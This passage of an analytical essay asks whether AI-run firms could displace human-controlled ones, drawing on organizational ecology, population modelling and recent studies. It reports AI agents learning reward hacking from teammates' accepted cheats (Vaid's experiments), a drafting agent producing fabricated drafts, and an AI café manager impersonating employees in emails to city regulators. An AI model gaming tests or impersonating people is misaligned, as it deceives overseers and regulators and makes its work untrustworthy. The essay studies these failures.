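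Copying lets the firm give two copies of an agent the same task under different descriptions and compare the results. For example, it could submit the same invoice under two suppliers' names. A manager can't easily run this experiment on an employee, who would remember the first invoice. But the test finds only the differences that somebody thought to look for, and the firm needs someone who knows enough to design it.

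### Teams of agents

Human organizations get dependable work from undependable people partly by having them check one another. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, applied this idea to a group of AI agents that write documents. One agent drafts the text, another checks it against the sources, and a third evaluates the argument without access to the sources. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent judged 52% of the drafts it reviewed to be fabricated and sent them back.

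The system finished 69% of its projects, at an average cost of $0.29 per completed project. When Waites gave it a task it could not do honestly, it first made things up and, after five rounds of criticism, moved toward refusing and suggesting alternatives.

These results suggest that separate checking helps, but Waites did not run a controlled experiment, and the 52% figure rests on the checking agent's own judgment. All the agents also came from one family of models, so the checker may have missed errors it would have made itself. If a checker catches only two of every five errors instead of four, it raises a 95% success rate to 97%, and the chance of completing ten tasks without an error is 74% instead of 90%.

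Working in a team can also make agents behave worse, because cheating can spread between teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work, and some learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, 33% of these agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat in the record with a note that it had been accepted, 94% cheated.

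Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected," and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

The shared record in these experiments resembles the one an organization keeps to account for its decisions. If agents learn from that record, keeping a full history of past misconduct may cause more misconduct. A firm could store rejected work where auditors can read it and agents cannot, but it would have to detect the cheating before other agents saw it. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

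### Which kinds of work can pass?

AI-run operations look most likely to survive selection in work made up of many short, text-based tasks where errors are easy to detect and undo. Examples are sorting invoices and answering routine questions about an order. An error rate of a few percent is tolerable there, because a second check removes most of the errors and a customer who gets a wrong answer can ask again. Exact copying is most useful in this kind of work, since the firm wants the same thing done the same way thousands of times.

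Long processes are harder to run reliably because errors accumulate, and few of the measured success rates are high enough to get through 100 steps in a row without a failure. A firm can break the process into stages and check each one, as Waites did. Whether it can do so cheaply enough to beat a human rival depends on how much the checker's mistakes differ from the worker's. AI is also weaker for now at work that depends on reading images, judging by where the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* fell.

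A high success rate is not enough when a single action, such as deleting records or sending a large payment, can ruin the firm. The firm can let agents prepare such actions but require a person, or a separate system with different permissions, to release them. This adds little work if such actions are rare.

The outlook is poorest for open-ended work whose quality outsiders can judge only by the producer's own account, such as research, auditing and much consulting. An agent doing this work can cheat and leave a record that looks fine, and customers may not find out for years. Selection is slow to eliminate human firms that do this too. An AI-run auditor could survive for a long time without being reliable, and if its competitors used the same model, comparing their reports would not reveal the problem.

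## Would human control be lost by firms changing or by new firms replacing them?

An industry can lose human control by conversion or by replacement. In lending, conversion would mean that an established lender transfers loan approval from its officers to an AI system. Replacement would mean that new lenders, which never had loan officers, gradually take the place of the old ones.

Conversion changes a core feature of a firm, so the 1984 theory predicts a higher hazard of failure, possibly as high as a new firm's. A lender founded without officers avoids this added risk because nobody there loses authority and no customer remembers an older arrangement. It still faces the liability of newness, as does any new lender run by people.

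If AI-run firms are reliable and accountable enough for their audiences, an industry can lose human control even if none of its established firms converts to AI control. Inertia keeps those firms under human control for as long as they last. This delays the loss but doesn't prevent it, because the firms eventually fail and founders decide whether humans or AI will run the new ones.

### A population of 100 firms

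The example below starts with 100 established firms, all under human control, and 5% of the remaining ones fail each year. A fixed number of AI-run firms enter at the end of each year. Nobody founds a new firm under human control, no firm switches between human and AI control, and neither kind of firm affects the other's failure rate. After 20 years, about 36 of the original firms remain (100 × 0.95²⁰). The table gives their share of all surviving firms.

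| AI-run firms founded each year | AI-run firms fail at 5% a year | AI-run firms fail at 10% a year | AI-run firms fail at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | 36% | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 22% | 29% | 42% |

About 35% of new American businesses last ten years, which is close to what a 10% annual failure rate would produce. But even if AI-run firms fail at 20% a year, four times the rate of established firms, five foundings a year make them 41% of the population. In the table, the founding rate affects the share of firms under human control more than the gap in failure rates does. Cutting foundings from ten a year to two raises that share by 36 to 38 percentage points, while quadrupling the AI-run firms' failure rate raises it by 20 to 23.

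Human control declines more slowly if established firms survive longer. With five foundings a year and annual failure rates of 5% for established firms and 10% for AI-run firms, the share under human control is 45% after 20 years. If established firms failed at 2% a year, the share would take about 45 years to fall that far.

The most important assumption is that nobody starts new firms under human control. If entrepreneurs start five such firms a year alongside the five AI-run firms, and new firms of both kinds fail at 10% a year, 64% of all firms are still under human control after 20 years. The share then falls toward half and levels off.

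Conversion speeds up the loss of human control. If 3% of surviving human-controlled firms convert each year and then fail at the same 10% rate as the AI-run newcomers, the human-controlled share after 20 years is 27%, compared with 45% without conversion. Doubling the converts' failure rate to 20% raises the share only to 29%, because a converted firm's failure doesn't restore human control anywhere. A higher failure rate after conversion therefore protects human control mainly by discouraging managers from converting.

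The example counts firms, which can be misleading because some firms do much more business than others. One large bank under human control may make more loans than a hundred AI-run start-ups, or a start-up with ten employees may take over much of the market.

### What happens when established firms adopt AI?

The most detailed evidence on established firms comes from American factories. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021. By 2021, about 23% of plants used some AI, for example to inspect products by camera or to predict when machines would need maintenance.

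Plants that used more AI were slightly less productive than similar plants. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.3% lower total factor productivity (output relative to the labor, capital and materials used). In a separate set of about 55,000 firms, comparing each firm with itself between 2012 and 2017 showed a loss of about 2%.

These figures may understate the harm, because well-run plants could be the first to adopt AI. McElheran and colleagues therefore compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. The plants without this barrier used more AI, and the researchers argue that this had little to do with how well they were run. The comparison implies a loss of about 44%.

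The estimated 44% loss is fragile and applies only to plants on the margin of adopting AI, about 3% of the sample. AI use differed by only about 8% of a standard deviation between plants that named the barrier and plants that didn't, so the method multiplies a productivity difference of roughly 5% by about twelve. If the plants that named the barrier were even slightly better run, much of the loss would disappear. As a check, the researchers looked at two groups of plants where the barrier did not predict AI use and found no significant difference in productivity there, which is some reassurance.

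Most of the productivity losses from AI use occurred at plants at least 25 years old. Useful routines also lapsed at these plants, where fewer ordinary employees reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the loss of such practices explains about half of the fall in productivity at older plants. AI use also increased the stock of half-finished goods. These results fit Hannan and Freeman's assumption that reorganizing makes performance less reliable. Among the youngest firms, by contrast, the estimated effect of AI on productivity was positive.

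Firms that had adopted AI by 2017 grew faster over the next four years, but this result covers only firms still operating in 2021. The study's main results are about productivity, profits and growth rather than closures, so they don't show whether adopting AI made firms more likely to fail.

These factories also kept people in charge. The survey defined AI as pursuing objectives set by humans, and a camera that flags faulty parts takes no authority from the plant manager. The losses are evidence about the effects of changing a core technology. A firm that also changed its form of authority might lose more.

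Older firms also seem to respond more slowly to generative AI. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared 464,877 American firms by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the more exposed firms cut staff, but the effect weakened with age and turned slightly positive among firms 25 years or older. Very large old firms were an exception and did cut staff, though only about a quarter as deeply as young firms. Inertia could explain the pattern, but young firms also change their staff more readily for other reasons.

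Few established firms had changed much by early 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives and found that more than 80% of firms reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

### Companies that reversed course

Some companies that replaced people with AI have hired people again. EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* describes three cases. Ford took back hundreds of engineers after quality problems with the AI systems that had replaced them. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed cuts to its customer service staff after finding that its AI was "unable to cope." The payments company Klarna rehired after its AI customer service got worse. EMARKETER reports that 32% of US hiring managers had eliminated a role mainly because of AI and later rehired for the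 same or a similar one.

According to The Washington Times (2026), customer complaints led e-commerce and financial technology companies to rehire writers, software engineers and customer service workers. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicts that half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will rehire by 2027. It adds that broader economic conditions, not just automation, influenced most of the recent cuts.

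These cases show that an established firm can undo a conversion, at least while people with the old skills are still available. They are poor evidence of how dangerous conversion is, because all three named companies are large enough to survive an expensive mistake. A small lender that made the same mistake might close rather than rehire its staff, so it would not appear in news reports of reversals.

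Rehiring staff doesn't necessarily restore human control, because a customer service worker may only read out what the system has decided. The Washington Times reports that IBM, Salesforce, Google and Meta added workers in redefined roles to help steer their AI services, which is closer to human control.

### Are firms tightening their approval rules?

Surveys of approval rules measure control more directly than staffing figures do. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed people whose organizations use autonomous AI agents. The share who said they let agents change live software after automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

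The August survey had 140 respondents. About 16% worked at organizations without autonomous agents, so the 56% is a share of roughly 118 people. Respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the July and August groups were separate. The share also fell among final decision-makers on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%, so their increase from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August doesn't explain the overall fall.

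The groups probably differed in other ways. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys, and it's unlikely that so many companies adopted them in a month. Some of the apparent loss of trust may also come from differences in who answered.

Much of the 56% also consists of plans. Of the organizations with agents, only 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, and they limited this to specific low-risk agents or changes. Managers can revise a plan in a month without altering the firm's structure, so the survey is better evidence of caution than of a return to human control. They had reason to be cautious, since 61% of respondents whose organizations test agents before release said that in the previous year an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers.

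### Firms founded around AI

Researchers have started to study "AI-native" firms, which founders build around AI capabilities. This is a looser category than AI-run firms, because the founders may still approve every important decision.

In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared AI-native firms with other start-ups from the same industry and period. The sample included tens of thousands of companies with venture capital and, according to HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, nearly 2,900 others backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. AI-native firms had 25% fewer employees but similar valuations. Their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower, and they had fewer levels of seniority.

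A firm with fewer managers has fewer people who could check what its AI does, but it may also have less to check. Kim and Koning attribute much of the difference to AI inside the product. A company that sells an AI translation service needs few translators, even if people make all its business decisions.

Reports of very fast growth should be discounted somewhat. In a survey of more than 3,400 start-up founders and leaders by AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, AI-native firms reported average revenue growth of 156% a year, compared with 65% for start-ups overall. The survey could not include firms that had already failed, and it counted a firm as AI-native only if it was less than five years old. Young firms can grow quickly because they start from almost nothing.

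Gupta and colleagues offer stronger evidence, from 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. After ChatGPT's release, start-ups whose work was more exposed to generative AI cut staff but became more likely to reach high sales and raise venture capital. The estimated staff cut was only about 2% for a start-up with average exposure (about 31% of its tasks).

They also found that the number of start-ups founded each quarter rose by about 6% in the more exposed markets, while the total stock of start-ups rose by about 1%. Investors with more exposure made first investments about 12% smaller, but made more of them. Replacement could therefore speed up if firms become cheaper to start. But a 6% rise is small compared with the range of founding rates in the population example, and they did not record how many of the new firms were AI-run.

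### Do AI-native firms survive?

There are no survival data yet for firms founded without human control. For AI-native firms, there are some counts of closures but no failure rates to compare with those of other firms.

*The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026) draws on closures handled by SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups close down. AI companies made up 14.4% of these closures in the first half of 2026, down from 17.7% two years earlier. Whether AI companies failed more often than other start-ups depends on their share of the start-ups that could have become clients. Their failure rate was about 40% of other start-ups' rate if that share was 30%, but about one and a half times the others' rate if it was 10%.

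The AI companies that closed had a median age of 2.3 years, compared with 3.8 years for the other companies that closed. Most AI companies are too new to have closed at age four, so this difference doesn't show that they close sooner. SimpleClosure expects the outcomes for this generation of AI companies to emerge over the next 24 to 36 months.

The largest group of closures SimpleClosure reported, 27.3%, was companies selling software to businesses, and more than half of these dated from before 2023. SimpleClosure thinks they struggled to raise money because investors now want companies built around AI. That would be an example of new firms replacing old ones, in an industry where AI may be a competence-destroying change. But the closures could also come from a general shortage of funding after 2022.

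### Trials of businesses run by AI

A few small trials come closer to a firm without human control. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its Claude model ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop rarely had a week with losses.

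One of the most useful changes was making the AI follow fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This fits Hannan and Freeman's emphasis on routine. Adding a second AI as chief executive helped much less. The second AI cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

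People still controlled much of the shop. They approved its purchases, stocked its shelves and stopped it from signing an illegal contract for onions.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs, the start-up that ran the trial with Anthropic, opened AI-run stores and cafés within a year. Its San Francisco boutique, which had many candles and no price tags, opened on April 10, 2026, and was soon "limping along," according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

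Andon Labs' Stockholm café took in 44,000 kronor in two weeks, but its AI manager also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The AI also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, a serious failure of accountability. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that the café's starting stake of 300,000 kronor fell to 18,486 in less than three months, a loss of 94%.

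Human-run cafés also often lose money at first, and nobody opened a comparable human-run café alongside the AI-run one. The trials are also partly exempt from selection, because Andon Labs can keep a failing café open to learn from it and some customers come only to see an AI-run business. The results suggest that AI managers were not yet good at running shops in early 2026, but they don't establish a failure rate, and newer models may do better.

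### What would a survival study have to record?

Existing surveys leave out most of what a hazard study would need. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) lists earlier surveys in Canada, Denmark and elsewhere that mostly record whether a firm has adopted AI. The Danish study also covers how widely firms use AI across their functions, but not what they use it for. A bank that uses AI to summarize meetings and a bank that lets AI approve every loan could give the same survey answers.

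For each firm, researchers would have to record:

- who can approve, stop and answer for each main kind of decision, with the date of every change and the results of tests that distinguish real control from ceremonial review;
- whether the firm lacked human control from the start or gave it up later, including attempts that it abandoned or reversed;
- its founding date, size, industry and finances before any change;
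- which AI model it depends on, because firms that share a model may fail together;
- how it ended.

How a firm ended matters because acquisitions are common among AI start-ups and hard to classify. SimpleClosure, citing PitchBook, counts 322 deals in 2025 in which a buyer acquired an AI or machine learning company mainly for its staff, up from 181 in 2024.

With these records, researchers could separate the effect of lacking human control (the content effect) from the effect of giving it up (the process effect). New AI-run firms and new firms under human control both face the liability of newness, and neither has converted, so a difference in their failure rates would be a content effect. Suppose AI-run newcomers failed 1.2 times as often as other newcomers, and converted firms failed twice as often as similar established firms that had not converted. The process effect would then multiply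 the failure rate by about 2 / 1.2 = 1.7, assuming that lacking human control raises the failure rate by the same factor in old and new firms.

Such a study would need many failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual level of significance, the number required is about

7.85 / [*p*(1 − *p*)(ln *r*)²]

where *p* is the share of firms that have converted and *r* is the multiplier on their hazard. If 10% have converted and the multiplier is 1.7, the study needs about 310 failures. With a normal failure rate of 5% a year, that means following some 2,000 firms for three years, and the researchers would have to start before most of the firms had decided whether to convert.
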